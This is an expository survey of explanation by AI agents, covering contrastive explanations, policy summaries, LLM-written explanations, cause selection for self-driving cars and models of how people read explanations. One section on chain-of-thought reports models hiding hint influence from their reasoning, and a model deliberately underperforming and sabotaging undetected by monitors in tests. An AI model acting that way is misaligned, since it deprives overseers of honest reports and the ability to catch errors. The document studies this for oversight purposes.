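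If the person asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the program can leave out most of the six reasons for fetching it. The agent could use either card to get coffee from the kitchen, so she evidently accepts getting coffee from there. The program drops the goals and conditions that the action shares with the foil, borrowing a colleague's card, and keeps two reasons, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. It also ignores the requirements of earlier actions, assuming she would have asked about those if they had surprised her.

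How many reasons Winikoff's rules leave out depends on the foil. If she asks why the agent didn't go to the shop, the rules keep all six reasons, because the paths to the kitchen and the shop separate at the top of the tree. One of the six is the agent's preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop.

If she doesn't name a foil, the program considers every action that the agent could have started with instead. It keeps any reason that helps explain why the agent chose its first action over at least one of these alternatives.

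Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes. Once the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the length of the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant as the full one grew.

### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff also ran an online study to test whether people do better with shorter explanations. He kept 104 of 161 responses, discarding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation side by side.

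| What the machine did | Contrastive explanation | Which explanation people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed the batter by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards the charging station with a low battery | It was not at the charging station | Full |
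| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It is with the rescuer, holding supplies it has not yet delivered | No clear preference |
| Flew towards the depot | It is not holding the supplies and is not at the depot | No clear preference |

Winikoff suggests that the pancake explanation did badly because it used the wrong foil. The program compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the first side was ready. But someone who had never thought of tossing it might have wondered why the robot flipped it when it did. The charging station explanation seems to have the same problem. Its foil was charging the battery. Flying to the station and charging are both responses to a low battery, so the program removed the low battery from the explanation, although most people would probably want to know about it.

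People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than people who saw full explanations. Their median trust ratings were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 for full explanations. They felt they understood the machine better in only one of the six situations, and were more confident that it had acted correctly in two. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or the amount of detail.

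Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In the spatula and charging station situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complicated explanations can lower confidence.

A mistake in the full explanation may also help explain the drone's lower trust ratings. In the drone's last two situations, the full explanation mentions a task to guide the rescuer, but the drone was delivering supplies. The contrastive explanation omits this mistake, which may account for some of its advantage.

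The study also measured how well people thought they understood, not whether they could predict what the machines would do. Because the machines always acted sensibly, the study can't show whether either kind of explanation would help someone notice an error.

### Showing a learned policy through examples

A robot trained by *reinforcement learning* tries out actions and adjusts its neural network to favour those that bring more reward. The finished network has no goal tree to trace, but researchers can instead show people what the robot does in a few well-chosen situations. They call this a *policy summary*. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes such a summary as a fixed number of short clips, each showing consecutive situations and the agent's actions in them.

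Randomly chosen clips would mostly show the warehouse robot driving along empty aisles. A method from 2018 called HIGHLIGHTS looks for situations where the choice of action matters. It uses the agent's *Q-values*, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy. The importance of a situation is usually

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

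Suppose the robot is at the entrance to the blocked corridor. The long route takes 14 minutes, while driving into the corridor and turning back takes 20 in all, so the importance of this situation is the difference, 6. In an empty aisle, where the robot can only go slightly faster or slower, the importance is close to 0. Each clip also includes what happened just before and after the important moment, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

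This measure can waste clips on choices that nobody would question. If the robot could drive off a loading dock, every moment near the edge counts as important, even if the supervisor is sure the robot will stay on the dock.

The viewer still has to work out the rest of the policy from the clips. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways she might do this. She might infer the robot's goal and predict that it will do whatever serves that goal in a new situation, or she might expect it to repeat what it did in similar situations. For example, suppose a supervisor sees the robot take the long route around the pallet. If she infers that its goal is to save time, she will expect it to use the corridor once the pallet is gone. If she goes by similarity, she may expect it to take the long route again.

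In simulations, summaries chosen for one kind of viewer worked less well for the other. Lage and colleagues also found that people reason differently in different contexts, and that choosing clips to match their reasoning can help them predict what the agent will do. So even an agent that only shows examples needs a model of how the viewer thinks.

### Putting behaviour into words

Language models made it possible to describe a learned policy in ordinary sentences. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, developed an early method with three steps:

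1. Record many runs of the agent and train a *decision tree* to imitate it. A decision tree asks a series of simple questions about the situation and ends in an action.
2. For the action that needs explaining, take the path through the tree that leads to it.
3. Give this path to GPT-4, with a description of the task and a few examples, and ask for an explanation.

GPT-4 can infer from the path which information the agent seems to use. If an injured person is in the next room but the path doesn't refer to her, GPT-4 can answer that she probably played no part in the agent's decision.

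Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated rescue mission with a medic who treats victims and an engineer who clears rubble. Thirty-two people compared GPT-4's explanations of ten actions with sentences from a fixed template and with a human expert's explanations. They preferred GPT-4's explanations to the template's, and did not prefer the expert's to GPT-4's. In a follow-up, the researchers let only five people ask GPT-4 further questions. They mostly found this useful when the agent behaved badly, for example by exploring every room before rescuing anyone.

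GPT-4 also made fewer false or unsupported claims when given the path than when given a sample of the agent's past actions or no information about its behaviour. One of the test agents always went north, whatever the situation, and a language model could easily invent a purpose for that.

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turned 50 runs of an agent into a written log of what it saw and did, then asked a version of GPT-4 to summarise its strategy from this log, without a decision tree. One agent, which could see only a few squares around it, had to find a key and unlock a door. According to the summary, it followed the wall on its right and reacted only to nearby objects.

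Six graduate students with experience in training such agents watched videos and wrote their own summaries. On average, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the model's points, counting partial matches as half. All six students rejected a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls around it.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the written summary was better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent. But people given the summary did only about as well as the other group at picking out the agent from three new videos. For the short-sighted agent, they were more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate.

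One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent turned at odd places. The language model received only a log, so any reason it gave for those turns was a guess.

Newer systems let the language model investigate an agent's behaviour. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five language-model agents to translate a user's question into calculations that can show which measurements mattered most, what outcome to expect under the policy, or what would have followed from a different action. Kim and colleagues tested the system on a controller for four connected tanks. For teams of agents, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) lists which agent does each task and in what order, so that people don't have to work out how the agents cooperate from a separate diagram for each one.

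*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) adds a way to check a textual explanation by turning it back into rules. For example, "the robot takes the long route when something blocks the corridor" would become a rule to compare with the robot's actual choices.

### Selecting causes for a self-driving car

When a self-driving car brakes, the causes include its speed, the road, the other cars and the traffic rules. A useful explanation must pick out the ones that answer the passenger's question. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, treats explanation as selecting causes in this way within a conversation, and therefore wants it to be concise, reliable and relevant to the listener.

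Her method builds a graph from recordings of real driving. Each node is a type of situation, and each link gives the probability that the car takes a certain action there and ends up in a certain new situation. Someone lists goals the car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross. The car's *intention* to achieve a goal is the probability that it will do so from its present situation. If the intention to avoid a collision is high and braking serves that goal, the program gives avoiding a collision as the reason for braking.

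A low probability can mean that the car chooses the wrong actions or that even the best actions often fail. Suppose one car brakes for pedestrians 60% of the time and always stops in time when it does. Another is on an icy road, where it always brakes but stops soon enough only 60% of the time. Both have an intention of 0.6. Montese therefore adds a *potential intention*, which is the highest probability the car could reach by choosing the best actions. This is 1 for the first car and 0.6 for the second, so only the first could do better.

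Montese next aims to explain how a car ranks its goals, for example when it gives up a lane change to stay safe. The work is unfinished, and she has not yet tested the explanations on users.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model looks for the causes of behaviour by running experiments in a driving simulator. The model can remove a car, add one, or test what would have happened if a car had acted differently. The simulator runs the changed scene, the model revises its explanation, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

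In one scene, a car moves into the left lane while a second car merges in front of it. When the simulator kept the first car in its lane, the car had to slow down. When the second car did not merge, the first kept its speed without changing lanes. The model's explanation was that the first car had moved over to avoid the second.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the AXIS explanations about 0.2 to 0.6 points more correct, on a five-point scale, than explanations the same models wrote without the simulator. This comparison favours AXIS because the researchers kept the best-rated of its explanations from several rounds.

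The judge's predictions were not used to select explanations, so they are better evidence. The judge identified the car's goal 56% of the time with no explanation and 45–59% of the time with ordinary explanations. With AXIS, this rose to 64–73% for four of the models and stayed at 50% for the fifth. But each figure has a standard error of about ten percentage points, and predictions of the car's next action improved for only two models. The judge also marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, though people may not want those details.

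### Is it the real reason?

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation gives the actual causes of the behaviour. A belief-desire-intention agent's explanations come from its decision procedure. If the warehouse robot rejected the corridor because its map showed a pallet there, the explanation cites that map entry.

A language model that reads an agent's log constructs its explanation after the fact. Suppose a pallet is in the corridor every weekday. One robot avoids pallets, and another has a setting that sends it the long way on weekdays. Their logs look the same, so "it is avoiding the pallet" fits both, though it is true of only the first robot. Using a decision tree doesn't remove this problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree only approximates how the agent decides. In this example, the tree could branch on either the pallet or the day of the week.

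Removing the pallet on a Tuesday distinguishes the two robots, because only the first then takes the corridor. AXIS does the same kind of test when it removes a car and reruns the scene. An explanation made up afterwards can therefore still be tested, as long as the simulator is accurate and runs the agent's actual policy.

### What language models leave out of their reasoning

An agent built on a language model often writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it acts. The model uses this text in reaching its decision, but the text can be an incomplete record of how the decision was made, because the model can also use information that doesn't appear in the text.

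In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was included. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have known that the hint had changed the answer.

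Those models date from early 2025, and a newer one has raised further concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower *monitorability* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to detect what Astra is doing by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

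In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra deliberately did badly on an evaluation without being detected by the monitor, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do under instruction but don't measure how often it hides things in normal use. OpenAI found no evidence that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, OpenAI concludes that checking a model's alignment will need methods beyond reading its reasoning.

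In 2025, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reports a further worry about Astra's design, a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts Fortune spoke to were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

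Such an agent's written reasoning is useful evidence but not a complete record. If the warehouse robot ran on a language model and wrote that it was avoiding a pallet, the supervisor would still learn more by seeing what the robot did once the pallet was gone.

### People don't always know their own reasons

The supervisor's explanations have a similar weakness. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied it.

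Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would, rather than by observing their own thinking. These explanations can still be correct. But the supervisor may sincerely say that she sent the robot the long way for safety when she did it from habit.

An agent should therefore treat a stated reason as evidence that could be wrong. In the earlier example, the supervisor's answer "time" lowered the probability that she cared about safety from 88% to 28%, assuming that 95% of such answers are right. If only 70% are right, the probability falls to 76%.

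The robot can also check her reason, just as she might check the robot's. She may say she avoids the corridor because people walk there. If she still takes the long route on Sundays when the building is empty, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

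## How much to explain to a person with limited time and memory

An explanation can give the real reason for an action and still be useless to a supervisor who has only ten seconds to read it. Each extra sentence may help her, but it also takes time to read and effort to remember, so an agent has to decide how much to say.

### Usefulness minus cost

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat an explanation as a message to a listener who has something to decide. Their subject is causal explanation in general, not AI agents, but their rule for choosing a message suits an agent well. The speaker picks message $m$ with probability

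$$P(m)\propto e^{\beta\,[U(m)-\text{Cost}(m)]}.$$

$U(m)$ is the usefulness of the message, which is the reward the listener can expect from whatever he does after hearing it. The cost term covers the effort of producing and understanding the message, which may depend on its length, obscurity or complexity. This is the same Boltzmann formula as before, applied to messages instead of actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot is taking the long route. It can tell the supervisor that the corridor is blocked, list every route and its travel time, or stay silent. With invented values and $\beta=1$, the rule gives the following probabilities. The last column doubles the costs to represent a supervisor in a hurry.

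| Message | Usefulness | Cost | Probability | Probability if she is in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The corridor is blocked" | 3 | 0.5 | 71% | 83% |
| Full breakdown | 3.4 | 2 | 24% | 6% |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 6% | 11% |

The full breakdown is the most useful message, but it adds only 0.4 to usefulness while adding 1.5 to cost. It would become the best choice if its cost fell below 0.9, for example because the supervisor was on a break and curious. A robot has no reason to choose at random, so it could set $\beta$ very high and always send the message with the highest usefulness minus cost. Moderate values of $\beta$ are mainly useful for describing human speakers.

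A message can be informative without being useful. In one of Harding and colleagues' examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby, is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch causes fires, drought does, either is enough, or it takes both. In fact it takes both. "Because of the thatch" rules out one of the wrong possibilities and "because of the drought" rules out another, so the two explanations are equally informative, but only the first helps Bob decide what to do about his roof.

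In the example, replacing the roof is worth 0, and keeping it is worth −1 if thatch can contribute to a fire and +1 if it can't. If Bob takes the answers literally and chooses by a Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$, he replaces the roof 62% of the time with no explanation, 73% of the time after hearing about the thatch, and 58% of the time after hearing about the drought. The statement about the drought is true, but it leaves him worse off than no explanation. Someone with the same beliefs who always took the best option would replace the roof in all three cases, so the answers affect the choice only because of Bob's limits.

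A speaker who doesn't know what the listener has to decide, as is often the case, can consider several decisions he might face and weight them by how likely they are. If she can't list any, Harding and colleagues suggest imagining that he has to change the outcome by changing one thing. He scores a point for each situation that could have arisen in which this works. The best explanation helps him pick the right thing to change. In the warehouse, moving the pallet would change the robot's route and charging its battery wouldn't, so the robot should mention the pallet.

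### Judging an explanation by the decisions that follow

Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's expected reward after hearing it, minus their expected reward without it. Guo and colleagues test the same idea experimentally. They give the explanation to some people and not to others, and call the difference in the quality of the two groups' decisions the explanation's *behavioural value*.

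They also calculate how much there was to gain, called the *theoretic value*, by comparing a perfect reasoner who knows everything about the case with one who knows only the general odds.

Suppose the robot's map shows a pallet in the corridor, and entries like this are right 70% of the time. As before, the long route takes 14 minutes. If the supervisor overrides the robot and sends it into the corridor, the trip takes 10 minutes, or 20 if it has to turn back. A supervisor who knew only the 70% figure would always let the robot take the long route, because overriding takes 17 minutes on average. One who always knew the state of the corridor would average 12.8 minutes. Information about a particular morning can therefore save at most 1.2 minutes a trip on average.

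Now suppose the supervisor doesn't know the odds and always overrides the robot. When the robot starts telling her about the pallet, she stops overriding it. Her average falls from 17 minutes to 14, so the explanation has a behavioural value of three minutes, more than twice the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues consider such a result a sign of a badly designed task. The supervisor initially did worse than someone who knew only the odds, and telling her the odds would have helped her just as much.

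They apply the test to two published experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's output raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from something other than the information in the highlighting.

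In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and the explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that the researchers could have predicted this before designing any explanations, by running a small trial without them. The trial would have shown that people's unaided judgements already reflected almost everything the explanations could have told them about the answer.

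A third analysis varied the number of descriptions a reader received. The task was to decide whether someone had trained a language model on toxic comments, using descriptions of one to five patterns in the model's internal activity. For a perfect reasoner, the value of the descriptions levelled off after three. Simulated readers, played by another language model, Qwen3-14B, kept improving, gaining 2 points of accuracy with three descriptions and 4 points with five. So a reader who hasn't made full use of the first few descriptions can still benefit from more, even when the extra ones add almost no new information. This may not hold for people, who might get tired as the explanation gets longer.

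### Three recipients, three messages

The first section covered Guo and colleagues' theorem about a perfect reasoner. They also describe three kinds of imperfect reasoner and what each can gain from an explanation.

A *misinformed* person works from an imprecise version of the facts. The supervisor may have the robot's whole map on her screen but only glance at it and miss a pallet among forty symbols. An explanation helps her if it is easier to take in than the map, such as "the corridor is blocked."

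A *misoptimising* person has the right beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action. An explanation can help her judge whether the agent's recommendation is right. In one simple model, she follows the recommendation with a probability equal to her estimate of how likely it is to be correct, and otherwise makes her own unreliable choice. Telling her that the corridor would take 20 minutes and the long route 14 lets her check the robot's choice and follow it with more confidence.

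An *uninformed* person doesn't know how the facts of a case relate to the right decision or how often the agent is right. On her first day, a new supervisor can't tell whether a pallet on the map is a good reason for a detour, because she doesn't know if anyone keeps the map up to date. A reason alone doesn't help her, so she needs a direct statement about the world, such as "these map entries are right 70% of the time."

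An agent that can't tell which kind of person it is dealing with might have to include all three messages, and the person would need more time and effort to read them.

### Leaving out what she already knows

People in conversation rely on *common ground*, the beliefs they share and know that they share. An agent can keep its explanation short by giving only the reasons that the person doesn't already believe, called the *uncommon ground*. For example, a colleague who has just walked past Ann's empty office doesn't need the coffee-fetching agent to tell her that Ann is out. This rule is much simpler than model reconciliation because it requires only a list of the agent's reasons and an estimate of the person's beliefs.

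According to Harding and colleagues, speakers tend to follow this rule because repeating what someone knows is rarely useful. Suppose Bob is also considering a move to an area without droughts. If he knows nothing about the causes of the fire, the thatch and the drought are equally worth mentioning. Once he knows that drought was a cause, mentioning it again won't improve either decision, but mentioning the thatch will still help him decide about his roof.

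But sometimes the best explanation is something the person already knows. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause. He also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and he wonders whether to apologise for that too or avoid reminding Charlie of it. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew this, so an agent that filtered out every shared belief would have said nothing. But Alice's answer is useful because she would have mentioned the birthday if it had played a part, so Bob can infer that it didn't.

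The filter also treats everything a person knows as available to her when she needs it. The supervisor may have heard about the pallet at eight and forgotten it by eleven. In the three-shelf aisle, she knew every distance but hadn't worked out which order was fastest. A better filter would leave out only what she can recall and apply at that moment.

### Who does the work of perspective-taking

Alice's answer can be so short because Bob infers the rest by considering what she would have said if the birthday had mattered. If he took her words literally, both possibilities would remain equally likely, and he could only guess whether the second apology was needed. Alice could spare him this inference by adding one word and saying "only because you were late".

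Harding and colleagues assume that a typical listener takes this extra step. A rushed supervisor may not, and she may not expect a robot to choose its words so carefully. The robot could say "the corridor is blocked, and nothing else is wrong", which takes longer to read but leaves her less to infer.

The formula adds the speaker's effort and the listener's effort into a single total. For an agent and a busy person, it is better to count them separately, because a second of computing usually matters far less than a second of the person's attention. The agent should therefore do more of the perspective-taking than a human colleague would.

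The supervisor's model of the warehouse differs from the robot's in four ways: the pallet, the gate, the ramp and the charging dock. Suppose she needs to hear about only one of them and each takes her three seconds to read. If the robot lists all four, she spends 12 seconds reading and has to pick out the relevant one herself. If it shows only the one it predicts she needs, she spends 3 seconds when it is right and perhaps 16 when it is wrong and she has to ask again. Selecting saves her time on average as long as the robot is right more than 31% of the time. If it is right 80% of the time, she spends an average of 5.6 seconds.

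This calculation assumes that she notices when the robot picks the wrong fact. If it tells her where the charging dock is, she may accept that as the reason for the detour and never hear about the pallet.

### How people read rules and weights

Measurements of real readers are a better basis than a designer's guess for estimating how useful an explanation is and how much effort it takes to use. In *Rules or Weights*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use two common kinds of explanation and built a model of how they do so, called CoXAM.

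One AI system learned to sort wines by quality, and another learned to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Each used six attributes. The categories were called "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. One kind of explanation, *weights*, gives a number for each attribute. The reader multiplies each number by the attribute's value and adds up the results, and the sign of the total gives the answer. The other kind, *rules*, is a decision tree with questions such as whether the alcohol content is above 11%.

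First, 24 students thought aloud while they used these explanations. Sometimes they had to predict the AI's answer, and sometimes they had to change one attribute so that the AI would give the other answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified seven strategies:

| Task | Explanation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer | Weights | Roughly multiplied and added up the larger contributions |
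| Predict the answer | Weights | Went by a general sense of which attributes favour which answer |
| Predict the answer | Rules | Followed the tree from question to question |
| Change the answer | Weights | Calculated how far one attribute had to move |
| Change the answer | Weights | Moved an influential attribute by feel |
| Change the answer | Rules | Moved an attribute past one of the tree's thresholds |
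| Change the answer | Either | Repeated a change they had made before |

When the researchers hid the explanation, people had to remember it. One student had forgotten all the weights except the first.

CoXAM takes its model of memory from ACT-R, a long-established psychological theory. Each remembered item $i$, such as one weight or one threshold, has an activation

$$A_i=\ln\Big(\sum_j \Delta t_{ij}^{-0.5}\Big)-m_i+\varepsilon,$$

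where $\Delta t_{ij}$ is the time since the person's $j$-th use of the item, $m_i$ counts the ways in which it fails to match what she is trying to remember, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. She recalls the item with the highest activation, provided it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a person read a number once, 400 seconds ago. Apart from noise, its activation is $\ln 0.05$, or −3.0. If she read it again 100 seconds ago, the activation is $\ln 0.15$, or −1.9. With a threshold of −2.5 and a noise scale of 0.5, she would recall the number 27% of the time after one reading and 77% after two.

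Rules need more of these recalls than weights, which take one each. To get past one question in the tree, she has to remember which attribute it concerns, what the threshold is, and where each branch leads. If each recall succeeds 77% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed only 46% of the time.

Once she has the information, she has to decide. CoXAM uses a *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence builds up until there is enough for one of the answers:

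$$P(\text{Type 2})\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ae/\nu^2}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]\approx\frac{a}{|e|}\tanh\frac{a|e|}{\nu^2}.$$

Here $e$ is the strength of the evidence (positive if it favours Type 2), $a$ is the amount of evidence she waits for, $\nu$ is the noise in her thinking, and $T$ is the time she takes. For weights, the size of $e$ is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of the separate contributions. Contributions of 3, 1 and 1 give an $e$ of 1 because they all have the same sign, while 3, −1 and −1 give 0.2 because they mostly cancel out.

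With $a$ and $\nu$ both set to 1, she gets the clear case right 88% of the time and the mixed case 60% of the time. If she doubles $a$ to be more careful, her accuracy on the mixed case rises to 69%, but she takes nearly four times as long.

Finally, CoXAM chooses among the strategies by computational rationality, weighing accuracy against time. The value of strategy $s$ is

$$V(s)=U(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T(s)],$$

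where $U(s)$ is the probability that it gives the right answer and $\gamma$ is what a second is worth to her. The time includes one second for each item she reads and two for each calculation. In simulations of the wine task with the explanation in view, going by a general sense of the weights was right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while following the tree was right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7. The weights give her 3.4 more points of accuracy for 2.5 more seconds. If a second is worth more to her than about 1.4 points, she should use the tree.

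### What 340 readers did

In the main study, 340 people recruited online each made 40 predictions and 40 changes, about 27,000 decisions in all. Another 300 people, almost half of those who tried, failed a short comprehension check and didn't take part, so the results describe only people who understood the display well enough to begin.

People who had the tree in front of them correctly predicted 78.7% of the AI's answers about mushrooms and 74.8% of its answers about wine. When they had to remember the tree, both figures fell to 63.9%. Guessing would have given 50%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

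Whether rules or weights worked better depended on the data and on whether people could see the explanation. Rules did better for mushrooms with the explanation in view (78.7% against 65.6% for weights), while weights did better for wine from memory (72.3% against 63.9% for rules). Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is partly because the effects of the mushroom attributes don't simply add together and the mushroom decision tree was slightly smaller.

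Changing the AI's answer was harder. For wine, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules, and for mushrooms the difference was not significant. CoXAM's simulations suggest that some people did badly because they repeated an earlier change. CoXAM estimates that people with rules did this in about 43% of trials, and that it was quick but worked less often than any other strategy.

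The study also varied the length of the explanations. Some people saw a tree with two levels and others a tree with three, and some saw three weights and others six. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. At these lengths, accuracy depended more on whether people could remember the explanation and whether its form suited the data.

CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy in the 12 conditions to within about 2 percentage points for predictions and about 5.5 for changes. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted its settings to the same people's answers, so this doesn't show how well it would predict a new person's answers. For the mushroom task with rules, simply assuming that people follow the tree and occasionally slip did slightly better once the researchers accounted for the number of adjustable settings. They recommend using CoXAM to find problems before a study with real people,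 and don't suggest that it could replace one.

### When a shorter explanation is harder to use

An explanation can describe a single decision instead of how an AI behaves in general. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two explanations of this kind. The fuller one shows how strongly each attribute counted towards or against the AI's answer. The shorter one shows only the supporting contributions, and the reader has to work out which answer they support.

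In interviews with 20 students, everyone who saw the fuller version added up the contributions. The shorter version led to three strategies. Some students looked for earlier cases that resembled the present one on the important attributes. Others guessed the direction of each contribution and then added them up. A few looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the attributes themselves. This is a mistake, because high alcohol and low alcohol can be equally important but lead to opposite answers. Some students got confused and stopped using the explanation.

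The CoAX model therefore includes memories of past cases. A case that differs from the present one by a distance $d$ and that the person saw $\Delta t$ seconds ago counts with weight

$$\frac{e^{-\alpha d}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the differences matter. She forgets cases that are too old, and the rest vote on the answer. Suppose she remembers two equally similar cases, a Type 2 from 25 seconds ago and a Type 1 from 100 seconds ago. The recent one counts twice as much, so she answers "Type 2" 67% of the time. An agent that explains an unusual decision may therefore distort a person's next few predictions, just because the unusual case is fresh in her mind.

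Another 335 people predicted an AI's answers on one of three sets of data. Those who had practised with either explanation generally did better than those who had practised without one, even after the explanation was removed. While the explanation was in view, people with the fuller version did only slightly better than people with the shorter one. But with the shorter version, a strategy that ignores the explanation best matched 22–35% of sessions, depending on the data. Random guessing best matched 14% of participants.

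Leaving out the direction of each contribution makes the display simpler, but the reader then has to reconstruct that direction from memory. A word count doesn't measure this effort. For example, "blocked" is shorter than "the corridor is blocked", but a supervisor who has to work out what is blocked hasn't saved any time.

The evidence for CoAX's account of reasoning is mixed. CoAX fitted people's answers more closely than three standard machine-learning models did, but it has more adjustable settings. When the comparison penalized extra settings, two of the standard models did better than CoAX for the fuller explanation, where people's reasoning looked simplest.

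Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used simulated readers for experiments that would be expensive to run on people. As they increased the number of attributes from one to nine, the simulated readers got worse at predicting the AI without an explanation and better at it with the fuller explanation. If real readers behave the same way, more detail burdens them only when nobody tells them how to use it. No one has yet tested this with people.

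### From classifiers to agents

Both models describe people predicting the output of a classifier, a system that sorts single cases into categories. An agent instead acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. If her errors were independent, someone who predicts single decisions correctly 75% of the time would get all ten decisions in a sequence right only 6% of the time.

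A model of someone reading an agent's explanations would also need other strategies. To predict a robot's route, a person might infer its goal or recall what it did last time, as in Lage and colleagues' work on policy summaries. Both strategies differ from adding up the contributions of features such as alcohol and sulphates. Researchers would have to run new think-aloud studies, this time with an agent.

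The memory model would also have to allow for facts that go out of date. In the wine study, the AI never changed, so remembering an explanation well always helped. In a warehouse, a worker who remembers that a pallet blocks the corridor is worse off once the crew has moved it. By the activation formula, the more often the robot has repeated the fact, the longer she will remember it. The robot would have to tell her that the corridor is open again, even if its route no longer needs explaining.

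A supervisor also has to decide whether to override the robot, which depends on whether the robot is right as well as on what it will do. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that a model of shared decisions would need to include the person's trust in the AI and two mental models, one of how the AI decides and one of the correct answer. The participants in both studies had nothing else to do, but a supervisor's time is worth more during a rush than on a quiet afternoon, so $\gamma$ would have to change during the shift.

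Designers could already try out the finding about memory. If the supervisor can keep the screen in view, the robot could show her an exact rule, such as "I take the long route when the corridor adds more than four minutes". If she is about to walk away, a less exact rule such as "I avoid the corridor when it's crowded" may be more useful, because she doesn't have to remember a number.

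## How people's explanations correct the agent

An explanation from the robot gives the supervisor something to correct. Suppose the robot reports that a pallet blocks the corridor, and she sends it that way anyway. Without a reason from her, the robot learns that she disagrees with its route but not why. The crew may have moved the pallet, or she may want the robot to collect a parcel beside the pallet. If she adds "the crew cleared it at nine", the robot can remove that pallet from its map and still avoid others, but it should leave the map unchanged if she mentions the parcel instead.

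Mirsky and colleagues warn against treating a person's signals to an agent as interchangeable. The person may be commenting on a single action, a goal the agent has misread, a general preference, or how much help she wants.

A reason also lets the agent check the correction. In the three-shelf aisle, an instruction to visit the nearest shelf first, given without a reason, could reflect a preference that the robot doesn't know about. If she adds that this route is quicker, the robot can work out that it takes 11 minutes instead of 9, and tell her.

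### Marking a reason as wrong

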